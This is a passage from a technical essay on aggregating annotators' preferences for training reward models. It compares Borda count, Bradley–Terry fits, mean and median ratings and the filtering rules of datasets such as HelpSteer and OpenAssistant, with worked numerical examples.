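Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, regard the influence of third options as a defect. In their example, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Most people rank blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue. Without green, blue would have won three to two.

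Borda count thus violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two options depend only on how people compare those two. In the seven-annotator example, two annotators rank the responses B, C, A. If they moved C to last place, A would overtake B, 10 points to 9, even though nobody would have changed their mind about A and B.

The economist Eric Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) that this requirement is too strict, because where a person ranks a third option is evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose an observer knows a person's ranking of x, y and z but has no prior reason to expect the person to like any of them more than the others. If the person ranks z between x and y, then x and y are their best and worst options. If the person ranks z first or last, x and y are adjacent,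 so the expected difference in how much the person likes them is smaller.

In Maskin's example, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. Borda count places x first. If the first group instead ranks x, y, z, Borda count places y first, which Maskin considers reasonable because the 45% now seem to mind less if x loses to y. He proposes a weaker requirement, under which the order of two options may also depend on how many other options each voter places between them. Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets this requirement and five standard conditions, such as treating all voters alike.

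The seven annotators' ratings partly support him. The two who place C between B and A rate B two points above A, while the other five rate A and B only one point apart. But the annotator who gave C a 10 and B a 2 ranks them next to each other, and Borda count treats that eight-point gap as a single place.

Maskin's assumption about the observer is also doubtful for AI-generated responses. A batch of candidates may contain several poor answers, or many versions of the same answer. The number of responses an annotator ranks between A and B then reflects what the model happened to generate as well as how strongly the annotator prefers one to the other.

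Third options change rankings fitted to real votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used over 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous AI models. LMArena ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry method. Including or excluding one family of models shifted the relative rank of other models by up to four places. Some of this was due to having fewer votes, since removing the same number of random comparisons also moved models. But for 38% of the models, adding or removing one particular competitor raised their rank by more than random removal could. The competitors here are whole AI models, and some pairs were compared more often than others, so the data don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

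### Broadly acceptable or merely bland?

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as a rule that favours broad acceptance over strong support. Its defenders see the winner as a consensus choice to which no group strongly objects. Its critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Both views come from voting theory, and Halpern and colleagues cite no measurements of language models to support either.

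The critics are right in cases like the following. Suppose annotators rank a distinctive answer, a bland one and a poor one. 60% rank them in that order, while the other 40% put the bland answer first, the poor one second and the distinctive one last. The distinctive answer has a Borda score of 0.60 and the bland one 0.70, so the bland answer wins even though a majority ranks the distinctive one first. Adding more poor answers increases the bland one's advantage. With seven poor answers instead of one, the bland answer's score rises to 0.93 while the distinctive one's stays at 0.60.

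The result changes if the 40% rank the distinctive answer second, behind the bland one. With a single poor answer, the distinctive answer then wins, scoring 0.80 to the bland answer's 0.70. So losing a direct comparison to a bland answer lowers a distinctive answer's score only a little, and the score falls mainly because many people place it below plainly worse answers.

However, Borda count doesn't always choose the compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which points are added over three queries instead of over voters. One option ranks first on two queries and last on the third, for a total of 4 points. Another ranks second on all three and gets only 3 points, although it has the highest total utility. When voters rank three options, an option that everyone ranks second has a Borda score of 0.5. An option that more than half the voters rank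 first always scores higher, even if everyone else ranks it last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' own orderings. However strongly an annotator feels, the most they can do is move a response from the bottom of their list to the top. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences, which the researchers say could be dangerous to satisfy. It also explains why their imagined college-admissions assistant fails, since a low-income student's great need counts for no more than another student's mild dislike.

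## What does averaging numeric ratings preserve, and what does it assume?

A comparison records which of two responses an annotator prefers, while ratings also record by how much. A reward model trained to predict ratings learns each response's average rating, so a strong preference held by a few people can outweigh a mild opposing preference held by many. This weighting is justified only if a point on one annotator's scale means about as much as a point on another's.

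### Why squared error leads to the mean

Write uᵢ(y) for the rating that annotator i gives response y. The usual loss adds up the squared errors:

L = Σ (r(y) − uᵢ(y))², summed over all annotators and responses

The slope with respect to r(y) is 2 Σ (r(y) − uᵢ(y)), summed over the annotators. It is zero when r(y) equals the average of the ratings. For the seven annotators, C therefore gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if people report their utilities (how much each response is worth to them), least-squares regression converges to the average utility.

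Each reward appears only in the terms for its own response. If the reward model can assign any reward to any response, deleting C from the dataset leaves the rewards of A and B unchanged. In the Bradley–Terry fit, including C changes which of them gets the higher reward. But the annotators might have rated A and B differently if they had never seen C.

### Percentiles and utilities

Because a Borda score is an average percentile, Siththaranjan and colleagues can write the two approaches in the same form. Let Fᵢ(x) be the share of responses that annotator i values below x, counting ties as half. Then

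Borda(y) = average over annotators of Fᵢ(uᵢ(y))

mean(y) = average over annotators of uᵢ(y)

The annotator who rated A, B and C at 1, 2 and 10 contributes evenly spaced percentiles of 17, 50 and 83 to the Borda scores.

Converting utilities into percentiles shrinks differences most at the extremes. If an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises a response's percentile from 50 to 84. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three raises it only from 97.7 to 99.9.

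The college-admissions assistant shows the effect. Suppose 80% of its users are well off, a figure that Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest. They don't assign utilities, so assume for illustration that mentioning the Pell Grant costs each well-off user 1 unit and gains each low-income user 10. The average utility of mentioning it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

A reward model trained on these utilities favours mentioning the grant. One trained on comparisons sees a vote share of 20% and learns a margin of −1.39 against it, and that margin doesn't depend on how much the low-income students gain:

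| Gain for each low-income user | Average utility of mentioning the grant | Vote share | Margin learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 10 | +1.2 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 100 | +19.2 | 20% | −1.39 |

Averaging puts no limit on one person's influence. A gain of 100 units each for 1% of users outweighs a loss of 1 unit each for the other 99%. That may be right if the 1% are in serious need, but the result is the same if they are exaggerating.

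### When comparisons are enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled comparisons rank responses by average utility if two conditions hold. The first is that annotators' personal deviations from a response's average utility are independent draws from a distribution that is the same for every response. The second is that more than half of the annotators prefer the response with the higher average utility, even when its lead is small. The vote share between two responses then depends only on the difference between their averages, so a response with a higher average does at least as well against every opponent and also has a higher Borda score.

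This describes random slips of judgment better than differences in values. The Pell Grant answer breaks the condition, since its deviations are −2.2 for most users and +8.8 for the rest, while the alternative has none. Independence is also doubtful, because someone who likes one brief answer more than average probably likes others more than average too.

Pooled comparisons can disagree with the averages even when majorities agree with them. Suppose the four annotators who rated A at 6 had given it a 10, and the annotator who rated C at 10 had given it a 3. The means would be 6.71 for A, 4.57 for B and 3.86 for C, which is also the majority order. Pooled comparisons would still put B first, because every annotator's ranking would be the same as before.

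Comparisons alone can't always determine which option has the higher average. A gain of 3 and a gain of 10 in the table produce the same comparisons but opposite rankings by average, so any deterministic algorithm that uses only comparisons gets one of the two cases wrong. This proves Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which holds even with unlimited comparisons.

The difficulty arises even with a single evaluator. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two models, one that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and one that improves some wording on another. Two developers who agreed about which response is better on each prompt would produce identical comparison data, even if they disagreed about which prompt matters more. Training still makes such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation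 examples during a DPO run, the total loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

Vote shares from comparisons don't reliably show how much better one response is than another, although the Bradley–Terry model turns a larger majority into a larger margin. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The vote shares would be about the same despite the difference in stakes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a nearly even vote may also mean that the difference is hard to notice, not that it is small, and shows that collecting more comparisons can't generally separate the two explanations.

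### Do annotators share a scale?

Ratings contain the missing information only if annotators use the numbers in the same way. Suppose a lenient annotator gives good responses a 9 and poor ones a 6, while a harsh annotator gives them a 5 and a 2. If the harsh annotator rates only the good response and the lenient one rates only the poor response, the poor response scores higher, 6 to 5. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes the common reaction of discarding the numbers and keeping only the rankings.

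A milder remedy is to standardise each annotator's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average corrects for leniency, but it doesn't change the order if everyone rates every response, because it lowers every response's average by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for how widely an annotator spreads their ratings, and it can change the winner. Standardising the seven annotators' ratings of A, B and C gives averages of 0.23, 0.27 and −0.50, so B replaces C in first place.

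This happens because six of the seven annotators space their ratings evenly. Their standardised ratings are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, which are Borda points on a different scale. The lone 10 becomes 1.41, only slightly more than the 1.22 each other annotator's favourite receives. With two responses the change is larger, because standardising gives each annotator's favourite +1 and the other response −1. Averaging then gives the same result as majority voting, and the Pell Grant answer loses.

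A developer can reduce this problem by estimating each annotator's average and spread from many prompts instead of one. C then keeps first place unless the last annotator's ratings spread at least a third more widely than everyone else's. But the ratings alone can't show whether a wide spread means that this person has strong feelings or that they like extreme numbers. Using the raw ratings assumes strong feelings, and standardising assumes a liking for extreme numbers.

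Even if all annotators use the scale in the same way, its steps may not be equal. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, criticise researchers who evaluate generated text for assuming that the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" is as large as the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent". They recommend a model in which annotators perceive quality on a continuous scale and report the category it falls into. If τₖ is the upper boundary of category k and μ is the average perceived quality of a response, then

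P(rating = k) = Φ(τₖ − μ) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data determine the boundaries, so the categories can have different widths. In simulations based on real evaluations, this model detected differences between systems with 50 texts about as well as the equal-step model did with 100.

Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that when the steps between ratings are unequal, treating the ratings as numbers can reverse the order of two averages, and that no check within the equal-step approach reliably reveals this. Some statisticians respond that studies going back to the 1930s found standard tests to be robust with this sort of data. That defence concerns how often a test leads to the wrong conclusion across many datasets, so it gives little reassurance when two responses have nearly equal means, as in the seven-annotator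 example. If a rating of 6 in that example represented 7 units of value and the other ratings stayed the same, A would have the highest mean.

The scale's upper limit causes a related problem. If the scale stopped at 7 and the last annotator gave C a 7, C's mean would fall to 4.43, below B's. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used a seven-point scale and found that human annotators gave a large share of responses the top score. Those ratings don't show which of the top-scored responses was best, or by how much.

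| Change to the seven annotators' ratings | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.43 | 4.57 | 4.86 | C |
| The scale stops at 7 | 4.43 | 4.57 | 4.43 | B |
| A rating of 6 represents 7 units | 5.00 | 4.57 | 4.86 | A |
| Standardised within this prompt | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.50 | B |

An annotator's own ratings can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When annotators in another dataset rated the harmfulness of two requests that had the same meaning but different wording, their two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. If such errors are random, averaging over many annotators reduces them, but a project that collects one rating per response can't do this for individual responses. Averaging also doesn't remove wording effects that push most annotators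 in the same direction.

### Using the median instead

Replacing squared error with absolute error, Σ |r(y) − uᵢ(y)|, makes the reward model learn the median rating. The slope of this loss is the number of ratings below r(y) minus the number above it, so the loss is lowest where half of the ratings lie on each side. For the seven annotators, the median ranks A first.

The median doesn't require the steps between grades to be equal. If every annotator uses the same grades, any relabelling that keeps the grades in order also keeps the medians in order. So A stays first whether a 6 represents 6 units or 7, and whether the scale ends at 7 or 10. Conitzer and colleagues point to a branch of voting theory that works with grades, developed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. Their "majority judgment" method elects the candidate with the highest median grade. The method still requires annotators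 to agree on what each grade means, so a harsh annotator remains a problem.

However, the median ignores how far a rating lies from the middle. C's median is 4 whether the last annotator gives it a 5 or a 10. In the Pell Grant example, the median utility is −1 however much the low-income students gain. A single changed rating can also move the median a long way. If one of the four annotators who rated A at 6 had given it a 3, A's median would have dropped from 6 to 3, and A would have gone from first place to last. The same change would have lowered A's mean by only 0.43.

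### Turning ratings back into pairs

Many training methods, including DPO, need a chosen response and a rejected one, so developers often convert ratings into pairs. Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly selected lower-rated one. If a developer averages the seven annotators' ratings first, C becomes the chosen response and either A or B the rejected one.

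This loses the size of the gap, because C's lead of 0.29 over B produces the same label as a lead of 5 points would. It also hides the disagreement, since six of the seven annotators preferred B to C. As with majority labels, the loss then sets no limit on how far training widens the margin. The recipe never compares A with B, and it discards pairs with equal ratings.

The result also depends on when the ratings are converted into comparisons. Converting each annotator's ratings before pooling them gives the 21 comparisons that put B first under Borda count, while averaging the ratings before converting them puts C first. Two developers could therefore train on pairs derived from the same ratings and reward different responses.

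A developer who wants to keep the gap can train on it directly. If w is the difference between an annotator's ratings of a and b, the loss for that pair is

(r(a) − r(b) − w)²

With every annotator's gaps included, the best reward margin for each pair is the average gap. Average gaps always add up across pairs. C leads B by 0.29 and B leads A by 0.14, so C leads A by the sum, 0.43. A single set of rewards therefore fits all three average gaps exactly, which isn't possible for these annotators' vote shares.

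Another option keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but multiplies it by the strength of the preference, m:

L = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Averaging ratings in effect gives annotators more votes the more strongly they prefer one response. Suppose each annotator gets one vote per point of difference between their two ratings. The four annotators who rate A one point above B have 4 votes between them. Two others rate B two points higher and one rates it one point higher, which gives them 5. B wins the pair although most annotators prefer A. For any pair taken alone, the response with the higher mean rating gets more weighted votes, and fitting all three pairs together also produces the order C, B, A.

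Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced this weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and compared it with an older one, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which requires a larger margin m for stronger preferences. To set m, they averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points or averaged roughly zero. This cleaning removes lone strong opinions along with mistakes, so it would have removed the judgment of the student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant.

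### Which kind of feedback works better?

Developers generally prefer comparisons to ratings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes this to an assumption that people find comparing two things easier than scoring them. If both formats measured the same underlying preference, they should at least agree about which response is better.

Bansal and colleagues collected human ratings and, independently, human comparisons for 500 pairs of responses. The two formats gave different results on 59% of the pairs. Much of this difference comes from ties, since the ratings were equal for 40.8% of pairs, while annotators who compared the responses directly called 30.9% equal. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time. Disagreement between people also explains part of the difference, because a fourth annotator comparing the same pair matched the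 combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time. The 59% figure therefore overstates how much the format itself changes people's preferences.

Some of the remaining difference seems to come from the format. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately penalised the dense one for not following the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite an old finding from psychology in which people choose one of two options but rate the other higher.

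Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for training purposes, with the same responses both rated on a five-point scale and compared. The two kinds of judgment correlated strongly, at 0.90, but the comparisons were finer. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers then trained reward models and measured how often each picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard test:

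| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, preference strength ignored | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, larger margin for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses preference strength. The result for the larger-margin method shows that how training uses it matters too. The experiment provides little evidence about whose preferences should win, because the cleaning had removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

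To try to solve the scale problem, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Annotators reported that this took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A dollar is a more definite unit than a point on a five-point scale, but it isn't worth the same to everyone. A low-income student may value information about the Pell Grant highly but be unable to afford much for it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's answers by their standard deviation, which corrects for wealth but also removes real differences in how strongly people feel. They treat the developer's preferences, not the annotators', as the target, so they avoid the larger question of how to compare strength of feeling across people.

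In the most direct test, annotators judged two models that differed on just three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the gaps in what annotators would pay for each response favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In a larger experiment with real annotations, the gap-trained version produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for ordinary DPO. Weighting each case by what annotators would pay widened the lead to 56.7% against 52.8%, but ordinary DPO did better on questions of style, 66.7% against 55.6%. The theory predicts this pattern, because training on gaps gives up small improvements to secure large ones.

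More recent methods try to measure preference strength without asking annotators for a number. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". It learns from the data how large a reward margin each label represents, much as Howcroft and Rieser's model learns the boundaries between ratings. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from indirect signals, such as how long an annotator took to choose, and compares these signals only within small groups where they are likely to mean the same thing.

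*GOPO* (2026) trains the policy on the rank of each response's reward and ignores its size, because the comparisons used to train a reward model don't record how large the differences are. This reason doesn't apply to a reward model trained on measured differences. In experiments on image generators, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) found that using the full reward scores of all the candidates worked better than concentrating on the best one. Those scores came from reward models, so the result doesn't show whether human ratings are accurate enough to provide the same benefit.

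The evaluation method can also affect whether comparisons appear to be better training data than ratings. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one.

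## Which aggregation rules do published preference datasets use?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on each contractor's comparisons without merging them. The OpenAssistant project merged its volunteers' rankings with an election method called ranked pairs, and NVIDIA averages the three scores that agree most. Developers also affect the result before combining any judgments, by choosing annotators and discarding outlying answers.

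### Splitting one contractor's ranking into pairs

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, selecting them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers in a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the model therefore learned their preferences as well as the contractors'. However, the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the first group.

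One contractor usually ranked all the responses to a prompt, so there were usually no votes to combine. The researchers first shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They then processed each ranking as a unit and divided its loss by the number of pairs it contained, so that long rankings didn't outweigh short ones. To the extent that the reward model generalises across the 33,000 training prompts, the result tends toward Borda count.

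### Merging rankings with ranked pairs

OpenAssistant was an open project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that three volunteers had to rank the replies to a message. The guidelines told them to judge accuracy and helpfulness and to set aside personal beliefs. To merge the rankings, the project used a variant of ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It works as follows:

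1. For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers prefer each one.
2. Sort the winning results from the strongest to the weakest.
3. Go down the list and draw an arrow from each winner to the loser, but skip any arrow that would complete a cycle.
4. Put the reply that no arrow points to in first place, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

For the seven annotators and three responses, the first arrow goes from B to C because B won that vote 6–1. The arrows from A to B and from A to C come next, since A won both votes 4–3. No arrow points to A, so A ranks first, followed by B and then C. Copeland gives the same order.

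The skipping step matters only when there is a cycle. Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. Ranked pairs draws the first two arrows and skips the third, so A comes first.

With only three volunteers, every win in a cycle among three replies is 2–1. If all three volunteers preferred A to B, the two or more who preferred B to C would also prefer A to C, so C couldn't beat A. The size of the wins therefore can't settle the cycle, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties, which Kilcher and colleagues don't specify.

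This problem may have been rare. The collection settings changed during the project, but the ones Kilcher and colleagues list allow at most two replies to each message, and with two replies, ranked pairs gives the same result as a majority vote.

To train reward models, the project split each merged ranking into pairs and used the same loss as InstructGPT. As with majority labels, this discards the margin of each win and sets no limit on the top reply's reward, though Kilcher and colleagues mention an optional penalty that keeps the rewards from diverging.

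### Averaging the scores that agree most

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 US-based annotators rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each response at first, and two more rated it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped the prompt if those still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. They trained the reward model to predict the ratings by regression.

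The vendor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This removes careless people, but it can also remove careful people with unusual preferences. Together, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may disagree because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and say they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise.

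The slides that accompany Wang, Dong and colleagues' *HelpSteer2* illustrate the rule with five ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The mean of all five is 0.8, while the mean of the closest three is 0. This is an improvement if the 4 is a mistake, but the rule also removes real disagreement. With ratings of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, the mean of all five is 2.4, while the mean of the closest three is 4 because both ratings of 0 are excluded.

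The rule is therefore closer to a median than to a mean. The closest three ratings are always adjacent when sorted, so with five ratings they include the median. For the seven annotators, the rule keeps three 6s for A, three 5s for B and three 4s for C. This ranks A first and C last, although C had the highest mean.

Unlike the median, the rule can leave the result undecided. If five people rate a response 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the lowest three ratings and the highest three are equally close together. Their means are 0.67 and 3.33, and both sets are within the 2-point limit.

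### How filtering creates unanimous labels

NVIDIA later applied a similar rule to comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators scored each pair from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), excluding 0. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with specialists for science, code and languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair. As before, the label was the rounded average of the three closest scores, and the researchers didn't train on pairs where those scores differed by more than 2 points or where the label was 0.

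Together these steps remove all disagreement about which response is better from the training data. If three scores are within 2 points of each other but differ in sign, they must be a mix of −1 and 1. Their average is −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair is excluded. In every remaining pair, the three annotators whose scores were kept prefer the same response. They are a majority of any panel of three to five, so the label always matches the majority's choice.

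Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −2, −2, 3 and 3. Their average is 0, but the rule discards the two 3s and produces a label of −2, meaning that Response 1 is better. Because the training loss is multiplied by the strength of the preference, this divided pair has twice the weight of a pair that all five annotators scored −1.

The filtering also makes the usual reliability figures hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference with a version of Cohen's κ, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the outlier filter and 0.878 after they removed the zeros, which they take as evidence of reliable data. But if three annotators chose all their scores at random, the same two steps would raise κ from 0 to 0.83 and then to 0.86.

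The share of pairs that pass the 2-point limit is more informative. About 90% of the real pairs passed, whereas only 28% of the random pairs would, although the researchers could often choose the closest three scores from a larger panel. So the annotators agreed far more than they would by chance, but the raw 0.489 is a better measure of their agreement than 0.878.

Averaging strengths also assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way, and in HelpSteer3 they may not. Labels for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster around −2 and 2, while labels for multilingual prompts cluster around 0. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the cause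 is a difference between the vendors' annotators, that difference also affects how much weight each group of prompts receives in training.

### What others can recover from the released labels

Developers need the individual judgments to replace a dataset's aggregation rule with another. NVIDIA's page for the public *HelpSteer 3* release lists individual scores from up to three annotators for each pair. In one example, scores of −1, −3 and −2 produce a label of −2. If these are the three scores that survived the filter, as their number suggests, anyone who calculates vote shares from them will get 0 or 1 for every pair with a nonzero label.

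An audit in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits this reading. The labels and the scores behind them agreed on direction in 100% of cases at every strength above 0. As an independent check, the audit withheld one annotator's score and selected cases in which the others agreed on direction. The stronger the remaining scores were, the better they predicted the direction of the withheld one. However, NVIDIA's filter would produce much of this pattern by itself. If one of the remaining scores is 2, any opposing score is at least 3 points away, and the filter would have excluded the pair.

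Some training code also discards the strength of the preference. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the dataset for DPO, uses only the sign of the label to pick the chosen and rejected responses. If the label is 0, the code puts Response 1 in both positions. The two log-probabilities then cancel and the loss is constant, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

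In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those for the HelpSteer2 prompts that NVIDIA had dropped. MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could declare a tie or call a preference slight or significant. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

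Zhang and colleagues then examined samples of the divided pairs to find out why people disagreed. In HelpSteer2, they attributed the disagreement to response length in 44% of cases, formatting in 32% and errors in the responses in 24%, with some pairs in more than one category. The researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs. Even so, the figures suggest that filtering out divided pairs removes many differences of taste along with the mistakes.

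OpenAssistant's rule amounts to a majority vote when a message has two replies, while HelpSteer2 averages ratings, although both have been cited as examples of majority voting as standard practice. For MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority labels and on every annotation separately. A panel of four often has no majority. If each member independently prefers a given response with a probability of 60% and nobody declares a tie, the panel splits two to two 35% of the time.

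In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train on soft labels instead of majority votes, using MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Soft labels from small panels are imprecise. If 60% of people prefer a response, the vote share in a random panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take a panel of 96. A reward model can average out some of this error across similar prompts, but a single soft label from MultiPref or HelpSteer is only a rough estimate of what people in general prefer.

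### AI judges and undisclosed methods

Some datasets have no human judgments to combine because they use an AI judge. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Averaging one judge's scores for several qualities, such as accuracy and helpfulness, determines how much each quality counts, but it doesn't show how many people would agree with that weighting. In their HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, a bias that would remain however the scores were averaged.

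Leading laboratories have published much less about their own preference data. The HelpSteer2 paper (Wang et al., 2024) reported that most proprietary and open models came without detailed information about it. Meta reported using over a million binary comparisons for Llama 2, and for Llama 3 it gave a combined total of 10 million examples for fine-tuning and preference modelling. Neither figure shows how many people judged each item or what happened when they disagreed.

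OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is more specific. It gives the label format, the usual number of annotators and the loss, but it dates from 2022. According to the HelpSteer3 paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data in 2025.

| Dataset | Label format | Stated rule | What it amounts to in training | Individual labels released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | One contractor ranks 4–9 responses | Split each ranking into pairs | Pooled labels, tending toward Borda count across similar prompts | No |
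| OpenAssistant | Three volunteers rank the replies | Ranked pairs | Majority vote for two replies, a merged ranking for more | Merged ranks only |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 people rate each response from 0 to 4 | Mean of the closest three ratings | Regression on a value near the median | Yes, since 2025 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3–5 people score each pair from −3 to 3 | Rounded mean of the closest three scores, without wide splits or zeros | Majority labels weighted by strength | Up to three per pair |
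| MultiPref | Four people compare each pair, with ties and strengths | Majority vote or separate annotations, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments | Majority labels or pooled labels | Yes, since 2025 |

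## What happens when majority preferences form a cycle?

Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other, both times by two votes to one. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of annotators makes up each majority. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whichever response a developer rewards most, there is another that two of the three annotators prefer.

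### What each rule does with the cycle

Every response has a Copeland score of 1 and earns 3 Borda points, so both rules produce a three-way tie. A reward model therefore gives all three the same reward, whether it trains on majority or pooled labels. It predicts a 50% to 50% vote split for each pair, although the real split is 67% to 33%.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, rewards can agree with every majority preference only when there is no cycle. This is true for any method of setting rewards, because rewards are numbers, and A's number can't be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. If there are no ties or cycles, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any rewards in that order agree with all of them. But training on pooled labels may not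 find such rewards, as happened with the seven annotators.

When the rewards are equal, they cancel out of the formula for the trained policy, which then equals the base model. If the base model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the trained policy does the same at every value of β, so the annotators' judgments have no effect on the choice among the three.

In a less symmetrical cycle, Borda count usually picks a winner. In the ranked-pairs example, three people ranked the responses A, B, C, two ranked them B, C, A and two ranked them C, A, B. Copeland again gives a three-way tie, but the Borda points are 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. The fitted rewards are 0.19, 0 and −0.19, so the reward model predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, although only 43% of the people prefer A to C. If the base model gives the three responses equally often, the trained policy at β = 10 chooses A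 86% of the time and C 2%.

Mean ratings can't form a cycle, because each response has one average. But the order may depend on a one-point change in a single rating. If each of the three annotators gives their favourite response an 8, their second choice a 5 and their last choice a 2, all three means are 5. If annotator 1 gives A a 9 instead of an 8, A comes first with a mean of 5.33.

### Arrow's theorem

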